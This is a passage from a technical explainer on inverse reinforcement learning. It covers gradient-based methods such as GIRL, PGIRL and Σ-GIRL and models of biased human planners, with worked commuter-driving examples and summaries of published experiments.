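The weights that satisfy this equation form the null space of the Jacobian. The observer estimates the Jacobian only once before solving for ω, whereas Neu and Szepesvári's method solves the MDP again every time it adjusts the reward.

### From recordings to weights

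The observer first uses behavioural cloning to get a formula for the demonstrator's policy. The cloned policy must give several actions some probability, because the method estimates the effect of a policy change by comparing what followed different actions. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding a little Gaussian noise to continuous actions such as steering, or fitting a Boltzmann policy when the actions are discrete.

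The next step is to estimate the Jacobian from the recorded trajectories. Several estimators from ordinary reinforcement learning will do, including G(PO)MDP, which Baxter and Bartlett published in 2001. For policy parameter u and feature v, it is

∂ψᵥ/∂θᵤ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ [ Σ_{l≤t} ∂ log π(a_l|s_l)/∂θᵤ ] γᵗ [ φᵥ(sₜ,aₜ) − b ]

where i runs over the n trajectories and t over the time steps. The derivative of log π is called the score of an action. It is positive if raising the parameter would make that action more probable. The formula therefore measures whether the feature tends to be high after actions that a larger θᵤ would make more common. It counts only the actions up to time t, since later ones cannot have affected the feature at t. The baseline b is a number that reduces the noise in the estimate. Subtracting it introduces no bias because the scores average out to zero.

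Suppose the commuter behind the lorry pulls out in nine of ten recordings. The cloned policy then pulls out with probability θ = 0.9, so the score is 1/0.9 = 1.11 for pulling out and −1/0.1 = −10 for staying. Her discounted feature totals are again 1.71 and −1 when she pulls out, and zero when she stays. With b = 0, the estimated derivatives are (9 × 1.11 × 1.71)/10 = 1.71 and (9 × 1.11 × −1)/10 = −1, which exactly match the derivatives of her feature expectations, 1.71θ and −θ.

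The last step is to minimise the length of the gradient:

minimise ‖∇ψ(θ) ω‖² subject to ω₁, …, ω_q ≥ 0 and ω₁ + … + ω_q = 1

where q is the number of features. Without the second constraint the answer would always be zero weights. The first requires the observer to know in advance whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes each feature, which rules out the negative weight on tight gaps that maximum entropy produced for the commuter. Pirotta and Restelli prove that the problem is convex, so a standard solver cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The proof also covers non-linear rewards, as long as they are convex in their parameters.

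For an example with two policy parameters, let θ₁ be the commuter's readiness to pull out and θ₂ the distance she keeps from the car in front, and let the reward features be speed and comfort. The gradient of speed is (2, −4), so raising θ₁ by one unit adds 2 to her speed total and raising θ₂ by one unit takes away 4. The gradient of comfort is (−1, 2). The policy gradient is

ω₁(2, −4) + ω₂(−1, 2)

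which is zero when ω₂ = 2ω₁. Since the weights sum to one, they are 1/3 and 2/3. Both of her habits imply the same exchange rate, with a unit of comfort worth two units of speed.

Now suppose that keeping more distance adds only 1 to comfort, so that the gradient of comfort is (−1, 1). Her readiness to pull out still implies that comfort is worth twice as much as speed, but her following distance implies that it is worth four times as much. No weights satisfy both. Substituting ω₂ = 1 − ω₁, the squared length of the gradient is

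(3ω₁ − 1)² + (1 − 5ω₁)² = 34ω₁² − 16ω₁ + 2

The minimum is at ω₁ = 16/68, so the weights are about 0.24 and 0.76. The remaining gradient, or residual, is (−0.29, −0.18), and its length is about 0.34.

Pirotta and Restelli also found a faster way to compute the weights of a linear reward, plane-based GIRL (PGIRL), which replaces the iterative search with a fixed amount of linear algebra. It forms the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between every pair of feature gradients, and treats each column as a point. In the second example the points are (20, −6) and (−6, 2). The line through them is perpendicular to (8, 26), and scaling this vector to sum to one gives weights of 0.24 and 0.76 again. With three features the points define a plane, and with more they define a hyperplane.

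### What a non-zero residual means

In the second example, the residual shows an improvement the commuter has missed. If she pulled out slightly less readily and followed slightly closer, in the ratio 0.29 to 0.18, speed and comfort would both rise. If the gradients are exact, no non-negative weights on these two features make her policy optimal.

Pirotta and Restelli list three possible causes of a residual. The demonstrator may be suboptimal, her reward may depend on something the features do not measure, or the recordings may be too few to estimate the gradient reliably. In each case GIRL returns the weights under which the demonstrator has the least incentive to change her policy. Pirotta and Restelli warn that these weights are trustworthy only if the residual is small, and how small it must be depends on the problem. If it is too large, the optimal policy for the recovered weights can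 be arbitrarily different from the demonstrator's.

More recordings reduce the sampling error, but they do not help the observer tell a mistake from a missing feature. Suppose the observer in the second example adds a third feature, the scenery, which the commuter's driving hardly affects and whose gradient is (0.01, 0.01). The weights 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96 now bring the gradient to exactly zero, but the recovered reward describes someone who drives almost entirely for the view. A feature that she cannot affect at all would be even worse, because giving it all the weight produces a zero gradient for any behaviour.

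Before fitting the weights, Pirotta and Restelli remove features that are constant, never active or duplicates of others. Having more features than policy parameters is a harder problem to fix, because many different weights may then make the gradient vanish. For this case, they suggest redesigning the policy or the features, or adding a criterion such as a preference for rewards that use few features.

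The size of the residual also depends on the units of the policy parameters. If the observer measures the commuter's following distance in decimetres instead of metres, one unit of θ₂ has a tenth of the effect. The residual falls from 0.34 to 0.07 and the weights move to 0.33 and 0.67, although her driving has not changed. A zero gradient stays zero in any units, so this problem arises only when no reward weights make the demonstrator's gradient exactly zero.

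### How accurate the weights are

Pirotta and Restelli derive a bound for the case in which the demonstrator is optimal and the only error comes from estimating the gradients. If ω is the true set of weights and ω̂ the set that PGIRL returns, then

‖ω − ω̂‖ ≤ √( 2 − 2√(1 − (ε/ρ)²) )

Here ε is the largest error in any feature's gradient, and ρ measures how far apart the estimated gradients lie. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape they span. With two features, ρ is half the distance between the two gradients.

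Suppose the true gradient of comfort is (−1, 2) and the observer estimated it as (−1, 1). Then ε is 1, ρ is 2.92, and the bound is 0.35. The actual distance between the two sets of weights is 0.14. As ε approaches ρ, the bound rises to √2, the greatest possible distance between two sets of weights, and no longer guarantees anything. A small ρ therefore makes the result sensitive to small errors, even when the estimates are good. ρ is small when the features respond to the policy in nearly the same way, as fuel use and noise might.

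The first experiments used the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the controller pushes a system towards a target and is penalised for both the system's distance from the target and the effort it uses. Pirotta and Restelli drew 20 random sets of weights for each problem size, from two to 20 dimensions, and tried to recover them from the behaviour of a controller whose policy they knew. The error fell as they added trajectories, and even a few gave a good approximation. Including a baseline in the gradient estimator reduced the error so much that, in two dimensions, ten trajectories with it gave a smaller error than 1,000 without it.

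In five dimensions with 1,000 trajectories, the plane-based version took about 1.7 seconds, while the iterative version took between four minutes and an hour, depending on the gradient estimator.

In practice the observer must also clone the policy. On a one-dimensional regulator, the weights still became more accurate with more data when the cloned policy was linear (the correct form) or a cubic polynomial. With a more flexible policy made of five bell-shaped curves, one of the three gradient estimators did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories.

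In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Pirotta and Restelli tested PGIRL on this problem with a demonstrator that chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. They recovered a reward, trained a new policy on it and counted the steps the car needed to reach the goal. PGIRL did better than all four rival methods when there were very few samples. With more samples it ranked in the middle because its reward favoured slow arrivals. Two of the rivals, CSI and SCIRL, also used extra samples generated with a heuristic.

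This result is encouraging about how the method handles occasional random actions, but it is weak evidence that the method recovered the demonstrator's reward. The reward had 49 features, while the policy had few parameters (nine, if the car had the usual three actions), so many different reward weights could have made the gradient vanish. A reward can also lead a car to the goal quickly without resembling the demonstrator's.

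### Ruling out minima and saddle points

A zero gradient is necessary for an optimum but does not guarantee one. Suppose a commuter averages 110 km/h. A reward that is highest at 110 has a zero gradient there, but so does the same reward with its sign reversed, which makes 110 the worst speed she could choose. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where her policy would be the best with respect to one parameter, such as speed, and the worst with respect to another, such as following distance.

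Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule these cases out with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected return. It describes how the return curves around the demonstrator's policy, and they estimate it from the recordings with the formula

H = E[ ( ∇log p(τ) ∇log p(τ)ᵀ + ∇²log p(τ) ) R(τ) ]

where p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy and R(τ) is its return. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy parameters, so they drop out of the derivatives and the observer does not need to know them. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is negative definite, the return falls whichever way the parameters move, so the policy is at a local maximum. A much better policy could still exist further away.

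The test is especially important for Metelli and colleagues because they don't ask the observer to supply any reward features. Their algorithm constructs them, so nobody knows in advance whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes each one. It starts from tables of Q-values and finds those under which the policy gradient is zero, that is, those for which

Σ d(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) = 0

where d(s,a) is the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes action a in state s. From each Q-value it then subtracts the average value of the state under her policy. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than her usual behaviour in that state, and the algorithm uses it as a reward.

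There are always many rewards under which the gradient vanishes. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so in a problem with 100 states and three actions, even the most detailed policy imposes at most 200 independent conditions on the 300 entries of a reward table, leaving at least 100 dimensions free. Metelli and colleagues note that a policy with more parameters narrows the choice further, but the reward must then fit every detail of the recorded behaviour, including accidental ones.

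They use the Hessian again to choose among the remaining rewards, favouring the one under which the return drops most sharply as the policy moves away from the demonstrator's. Finding this reward exactly is too slow for most real problems, so they use a shortcut. They discard every constructed feature whose Hessian indicates a saddle point, reverse the sign of those for which the policy is at a minimum, and weight those that remain by their total curvature. They acknowledge that this can miss the best combination, since a discarded feature might have been useful together with others.

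In a simulated taxi task with 100 demonstrations, a program trained on the recovered reward improved faster than one trained on the true reward, whether the demonstrator was optimal or acted at random 10 per cent of the time. Behavioural cloning was much more sensitive to the random actions. On a one-dimensional regulator with 20 demonstrations, a controller trained on the recovered reward got closer to the demonstrator's setting than one trained on GIRL's reward, and got there sooner.

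A reward that lets a program learn faster than it would from the true reward helps it copy the demonstrator, rather than describing what she wants. Such a reward gives immediate feedback on each action and penalises every departure from her habits. In the NIPS reviews of *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one referee doubted that it would still be useful if the environment or the available actions changed, and asked what the method offered beyond behavioural cloning. The referee also suspected that the taxi comparison was unfair, because the new method was given the form of policy that had generated the data and cloning was not.

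Building the features from the behaviour also means that GIRL's residual can no longer serve as a warning, because the method can always construct a reward that makes the policy gradient zero at the demonstrator's policy. If the commuter habitually leaves too late for her exit, late exits will count in the recovered reward as part of what she wants.

### Weighting the gradient by its noise

An estimated Jacobian almost never has an exact null space, even if the demonstrator is optimal, because sampling errors disturb every entry. GIRL deals with this by minimising the gradient, but it treats all entries as equally reliable. Σ-GIRL, introduced by Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, accounts for differences in reliability using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how noisy each entry is and how the errors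 are correlated.

Since the estimate is an average over many trajectories, its errors are approximately Gaussian. Ramponi and colleagues look for a corrected Jacobian that does have a null space and that makes the observed estimate as probable as possible. Uncertain entries can move a long way at little cost, while precise entries stay almost where they are. For any given weights the best correction has an exact formula, which leaves the problem

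minimise gᵀ C⁻¹ g, where g = ∇ψ(θ) ω and C = (ω⊗I)ᵀ Σ (ω⊗I)

under the same constraints on ω as before. The matrix C is the covariance of the gradient g, up to a factor for the number of trajectories, and the symbol ⊗ (the Kronecker product) arranges the weights so that they multiply the right blocks of Σ. The objective measures the gradient relative to its own uncertainty.

In the second example, suppose the observer's estimate of 1 for the entry giving the effect of following distance on comfort has a standard error of 1, while the other three entries have independent standard errors of 0.1. Σ-GIRL moves the uncertain entry to about 1.95 and returns weights of 0.33 and 0.67, nearly the same as in the first example. The mismatch is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If all four standard errors were 0.01, the same residual would be far too large to be chance, and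 the observer would have to look for a mistake or a missing feature. Changing the units of θ₂ has no effect here because the gradient and its standard error change together.

GIRL is a special case. The two objectives coincide if each policy parameter has the same amount of noise and the gradients of all features always have identical errors. These assumptions are rarely realistic, but they keep the problem convex. With a general covariance matrix, the problem can have several local minima.

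Ramponi and colleagues prove that the expected error in the weights is at most

√( 16 d q ‖Σ‖ / (s² n) )

for d policy parameters, q features and n trajectories, where ‖Σ‖ is the overall size of the noise. The number s is the smallest non-zero singular value of the true Jacobian, which is small if the features are hard to tell apart. Four times as many trajectories halve the bound. The result assumes that the observer knows the true covariance and that only one set of weights makes the gradient vanish.

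Ramponi and colleagues compared the methods on a two-dimensional regulator with more action noise in one dimension than in the other. Σ-GIRL came closer to the true weights than GIRL or relative entropy IRL, which needs an additional set of exploratory recordings. They chose the uneven noise to make the benefit visible, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. In a continuous grid world, Σ-GIRL recovered the weights almost exactly from 30 trajectories. GIRL also did well, but the other two methods did considerably worse. The demonstrators in both tests were simulated agents with a known reward, so the experiments show how well Σ-GIRL works with small samples but not how well it works when people make mistakes. Methods that group people by goal or locate change points build on the same likelihood.

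### People who choose inconsistently

The person who picked A 80 times out of 100 shows what the zero-gradient condition implies for a noisy demonstrator. Let her policy have one parameter θ, and let the probability of A be p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Her expected return is p r_A + (1 − p) r_B, where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the policy gradient is

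p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Suppose a demonstrator chooses A over B with probability p = 0.8. The gradient of her expected reward with respect to the log-odds of choosing A is p(1 − p) = 0.16 times the reward difference between A and B, so it is zero only if both are worth the same to her. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the same choices imply that A is worth 1.39 more than B. Under GIRL, or any other method that assumes perfect optimality, occasional lapses look like indifference.

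For the commuter, whose Jacobian is (1.71, −1), GIRL returns 0.37 and 0.63, the weights that make her indifferent to pulling out. The Jacobian is the same for every θ between 0 and 1, so GIRL would return these weights whether she pulled out on nine drives in ten or one drive in ten.

The problem remains when the demonstrator chooses more consistently. As p, the probability of picking A, approaches 1, the gradient almost vanishes for every reward, including rewards under which B is better. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.0099 times the reward difference, so its length is 0.0099 under a reward that is one unit higher for B. At p = 0.8 its length is 0.16 under a reward that is one unit higher for A. The implausible reward therefore leaves a much smaller residual than the plausible one, so a small residual is not good evidence for a reward unless the observer also knows how sensitive the policy was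 to its parameters.

Observing several situations helps, but it also distorts the estimate. If each situation has its own parameter, its part of the gradient is again p(1 − p) times the difference in value, so the situations where the person wavers count most. Suppose the commuter meets two situations equally often. In the first, pulling out gains 1.71 units of speed for one tight gap, and she does it 95 per cent of the time. In the second, it gains only 0.5, and she does it 20 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model fits both rates exactly with 53 per cent of the weight on speed. GIRL's estimate is 60 per cent, because it treats her lapses in the second situation as near-indifference. If she pulled out only 1 per cent of the time there, GIRL's estimate would drop to 37 per cent and the Boltzmann estimate to 45.

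One remedy is to treat the noise as something the demonstrator cannot change. In the regulator experiments, the policy is a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, and only its mean has adjustable parameters. Suppose the commuter's speed fluctuates around 110 km/h, and her reward penalises the squared distance from 120, which would get her to work on time, and from 80, which would save fuel. The gradient with respect to her average speed is zero when 10ω₁ = 30ω₂, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 however much her speed fluctuates. This works as long as her errors average to zero. If her speedometer reads 5 km/h too high, she actually averages 105, and the recovered weights are 0.63 and 0.37.

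For discrete choices, Metelli and colleagues use a policy that acts at random with a fixed probability and otherwise follows a Boltzmann rule. If the 80/20 chooser picks at random 40 per cent of the time, she must pick A the rest of the time. Her 20 choices of B no longer imply indifference, but the gradient now vanishes for every reward, so the observer cannot use it to infer her preferences from this one choice. The observer also has to know the 40 per cent in advance.

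Another remedy is to change what the demonstrator is supposed to be maximising. Suppose she values the entropy of her choices as well as the reward, with a weight of 1/β. The gradient becomes

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B − θ/β)

At p = 0.8, θ is ln 4, and with β = 1 the gradient is zero when the reward difference is 1.39. This is the Boltzmann estimate, so the zero-gradient condition and the likelihood approach give the same estimate once both allow for the same noise. For longer behaviour, an observer can return to maximum-entropy IRL. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the likelihood in this method is concave in the weights. The method requires the planning that GIRL avoided, and β remains an assumption.

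*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) takes a third approach, rating a reward as more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the demonstrator's performance comes to the best possible under that reward. The 80/20 chooser falls short by 0.2 per choice if A is better by one unit, and by 0.8 if B is. This measure therefore depends on which option she prefers, whereas GIRL's does not, because the gradient has the same length in both cases. A reward that values A and B equally still scores best, since she loses nothing under it, so the observer needs some further reason to exclude it. Computing the best possible performance also brings back the planning problem.

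All of these remedies assume that the demonstrator's policy has stopped changing. If she is still improving, a nonzero gradient may show the direction in which her policy is about to change. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer the reward from these changes.

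## Modelling people who plan badly, hold false beliefs or discount inconsistently

Every morning, the commuter plans to move over early but cuts across to her exit at the last moment. The methods so far treat this repeated mistake as noise or as part of what she wants. An observer can instead include the mistake in the behaviour model and estimate its strength together with the reward.

The natural place to describe it is the equation that an optimal planner uses to value an action:

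Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a) + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model a range of biases, each by changing one part of this equation. A planner with too small a γ is short-sighted. One who applies the equation only h times ignores everything more than h steps ahead. Replacing R with a function that magnifies losses gives loss aversion, and distorting P gives false expectations. Their optimist, for example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of ω times the outcome's value, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two outcomes worth 2 and 0 are equally likely, an optimist with ω = 1 believes the better one has an 88 per cent chance.

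The observer then infers the reward and the bias jointly:

P(reward, bias | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, bias) × P(reward) × P(bias)

For each combination of reward and bias, the observer runs the biased planner and calculates the probability of the recorded actions. This takes more computation than ordinary Bayesian IRL, because trying ten values of a bias parameter means solving ten times as many planning problems.

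### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, beliefs and discounting from short walks around a grid of restaurants. In one scenario, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop along the way, although an identical shop was closer to where she started. Her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers, and an observer who assumes consistent preferences can only explain it as noise.

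Hyperbolic discounting offers a better explanation. It divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 5, and the café, ten steps away, is worth 10. One doughnut shop is six steps away in another direction, and the other is seven steps away on the route to the café. At the start, the café is worth 10/11 = 0.91 to Alice and the nearer doughnut shop is worth 5/7 = 0.71, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the second doughnut shop, the café is still four steps away. Doughnuts are now worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the café 10/5 = 2, so she goes into the shop. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because each step closer multiplies both values by the same factor.

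Alice is a "naive" planner, who expects to value things later as she does now. Beth, another walker, is a "sophisticated" planner, who discounts in the same way but knows it. She predicts that the short route would end at the second doughnut shop, which is worth only 5/8 = 0.63 to her at the start. If a 12-step detour avoids the shop, she takes it, because the café by that route is worth 10/13 = 0.77, more than either doughnut shop.

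An observer can infer a lot about preferences from these routes. With the numbers above, Alice's route makes sense only if the café is worth between 7.9 and 12.5. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted temptation. The range depends on the discounting, and with k = 0.5 it would be 7.5 to 10, so the observer has to estimate k and the utilities together.

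Evans and colleagues describe each possible walker by her utilities, beliefs, discount rate, Boltzmann noise and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). They put a uniform prior on each, restrict the continuous ones to a grid of values, and compute the posterior by enumerating every combination.

The model represents the walker's beliefs as probabilities for facts she cannot yet see, and she updates them by Bayes' rule when she observes something relevant. Suppose a noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. Another possible explanation for her detour is that she was heading for noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop shut. In the posterior, a firm belief that the shop was open is correlated with a strong liking for noodles. If she did not think it was open, her route gives no information about whether she likes them.

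To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. They told 120 participants that the walker had accurate information and showed them earlier trips on which she had chosen the café. These participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. Other participants, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations without this background. In their explanations, false beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation, and the top three explanations matched the model's. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities.

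In the last experiment, a walker chose the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one, taking Beth's detour to get there. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she chose it less often, and 27 of 50 participants (54 per cent) agreed. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason as the model does, but it suggests that they were not simply counting choices. Agreement with human judgement is also only indirect evidence that the model is right, because the participants could be wrong about the walker in the same way.

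### Estimating beliefs beside preferences

Dynamic discrete choice models treat beliefs as one of three unknowns, along with the reward and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust give a single likelihood for all of them:

L(θ) = Π π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) × p_θ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward and the beliefs, not those of a policy. The first factor is the probability of each choice, and the second is the probability of what happened next. The transition probabilities p also affect the first factor, because a person's choices depend on what she expects to follow from them. Using the same p in both factors assumes that she expects what actually tends to happen, which economists call rational expectations. This assumption lets the observer estimate her beliefs from records of the environment and then treat them as known.

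Without a restriction of this kind, there are far too many unknowns to recover from behaviour. In a problem with ten states and two actions, a complete record of behaviour gives ten independent choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust count 211 parameters in the reward, beliefs and discount factor together.

A wrong assumption about a person's beliefs leads to a wrong estimate of her reward. Suppose the commuter can take the motorway or a side road. The motorway is 20 minutes faster when it is clear and 20 minutes slower when it is jammed. If she thinks it is clear with probability p, and each minute saved is worth ω to her, the motorway is better by 20ω(2p − 1) on average. She takes it 80 per cent of the time, so under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 this difference is 1.39. In traffic records, the motorway is clear on 60 per cent of days. An observer who assumes rational expectations will therefore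 set p = 0.6 and infer that ω is 0.35. But if the commuter believes the motorway is clear 90 per cent of the time, ω is only 0.087, a quarter as much.

The same calculation can infer beliefs from a known reward. If the observer already knew that a minute was worth 0.087 to the commuter, the observer could infer from her choices that she believes the motorway is clear on 90 per cent of days. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues used this approach in 2025 on professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, restricted the form that beliefs could take, and inferred what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. This is a test on real human decisions, but it works because a tennis player's aim is hardly in doubt, whereas the commuter's aim is what the observer is trying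 to find out.

### Plans that stop short

People also make mistakes because good plans are hard to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the path to the orange one becomes harder to work out without getting longer. A Boltzmann model cannot explain this change, because its choice probabilities depend only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to discover.

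*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. She draws a random limit on how many states she will examine, then searches forward from where she is, usually examining the most promising state next but sometimes another. When she reaches the limit, she adopts the route to the last state she selected. She follows this partial plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new limit and searches again.

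The observer's program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. The program extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem in advance for every possible goal.

One test puzzle is a maze in which a player opens doors with single-use keys to reach one of three gems. In one recording, the player uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, without noticing that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but the program still correctly infers that she wanted it.

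Tan and colleagues compared their program with a Bayesian IRL method that assumes Boltzmann noise. Eight people watched ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans, and judged the player's goal at regular intervals. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method's. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the Boltzmann method continued to favour the wrong gem, because it assigns a fairly high probability to people undoing their own actions at random.

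The accuracy results are more mixed. Three quarters of the way through a recording, the program ranked the correct gem first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the Boltzmann method. In a puzzle about spelling words with lettered blocks, the figures were 91 and 96 per cent. But this version of the Boltzmann method had the unrealistic advantage of knowing in advance which states the player would visit. Without that knowledge, it spent 55 minutes preparing for the gem puzzle and then did no better than guessing, whereas the new program needed about three seconds. Much of the practical gain therefore comes from faster computation rather than a more accurate model of human error.

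Those recordings came from simulated players. Tan and colleagues also tested the program on 30 plans from each of five people. It identified the goal 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle, where guessing would give 33 per cent, and 73 per cent of the time in the word puzzle, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

Jacob and colleagues estimate how much planning each person does. They assume that people use a search that can stop at any time and still give an answer, and they average over the possible budgets b:

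P(a|s) = Σ_b P(b) π(a|s; R, b)

A 20-step search also produces the result of every shorter search, so the observer can evaluate all 20 budgets in the time it takes to evaluate the largest.

They tested the model on simulated agents in mazes, on a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three, and on human chess games. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word, and in chess it is the number of positions the player considers. The baseline was a Boltzmann model for the mazes and the colour game, and for chess it was an established model that varies how strongly the search favours moves that look natural.

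| Task | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze (simulated) | 20% | 44% |
| Intended colour, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Intended colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large gain in the maze is a best case, because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same model they then fitted. On human data, the gains are tiny, and in one comparison the model did slightly worse. The estimated budgets were higher for stronger chess players, and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would understand them. These patterns suggest that the budgets measure something real about how people think,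 but they are weaker evidence that the method recovers preferences, since everyone in these games wants the same thing.

### Learning the bias instead of naming it

All these methods require someone to specify the bias in advance, and choosing the wrong one can lead them to infer the wrong reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

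Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. The network's layers resemble repeated applications of the planning equation, but the network learns the details of each update from examples. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

Behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a reward, so the method needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This excludes people who improve with practice, whom Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The assumption is also insufficient, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two ways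 of ruling out such explanations.

One option is to assume that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and gradient descent then used the learned planner to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The other option is to assume that the person is close to optimal. The network first learned to plan from 7,000 simulated optimal policies, and gradient descent then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

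The experiments used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares and 12 simulated demonstrators. Six of these were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the reward an optimal planner would collect if it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. For a fair comparison, the methods that assumed an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator used the same kind of network.

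| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Overconfident without noise | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model, and it outperformed the Boltzmann assumption by seven to ten points. The benefit was greatest for noisy hyperbolic discounters when the observer knew some of the rewards. For other demonstrators, one of the standard assumptions did about as well or better.

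However, the network is an imperfect planner, and in many cases its planning errors lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from between 87 and 89 per cent to 98 per cent. The same planner, which did not model any bias, also scored at least 96 per cent for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise. It failed when the demonstrations contained noise that it did not model, and scored only 8.7 per cent for the noisy overconfident demonstrator. In these grids, a wrong assumption about noise could do far more damage than ignoring a bias. The grids may also understate the damage from biases, because a planner needs only the location of the best square to go there and stay.

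The assumption that the person is close to optimal was essential. Without the initial training on optimal policies, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. Yet the planner and reward learned without this training predicted behaviour best, so choosing a method by its predictions would have meant choosing a nearly useless reward. For the optimal demonstrator, they predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly after the walls of the grid had moved, compared with 64 per cent for the version with initial training.

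### When a bias makes preferences easier to infer

A known bias can make behaviour more informative. If the commuter always pulls out from behind the lorry, an observer who assumes she is optimal learns only a lower limit on the weight she gives to speed. If she occasionally stays behind it and he knows her β, he can use how often she stays to infer how close the decision was and work out the weights. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems an observer can learn nothing from optimal behaviour about which of many candidate rewards a person has, but can identify the reward exactly from Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

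They tested how common this is with simulated people, because real people's true rewards are unknown. The tests used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. In each problem, an observer who knew the exact type and strength of the bias watched 30 actions and calculated a posterior over the rewards. Seven of the eight kinds of bias, all except a form of loss aversion, had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward better than from optimal behaviour. Strong optimism was the most informative. Other strengths of the same biases made inference worse, so the result does not show that people's actual biases are helpful.

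A driving simulation shows how a driver's short-sightedness can help an observer infer her reward. The driver wants to merge between two cars and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges in the same way whatever her reward is, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about it. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she tries to overtake by leaving the road when she cares a lot about speed, and merges otherwise. Chan and colleagues measured the observer's success by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. With four equally likely rewards and no observations, the log loss is 1.39. It was 1.38 for the driver who planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 for five steps and 0.69 for three. A log loss of 0.69 corresponds to giving the true reward a probability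 of 50 per cent, up from 25 per cent before any observations.

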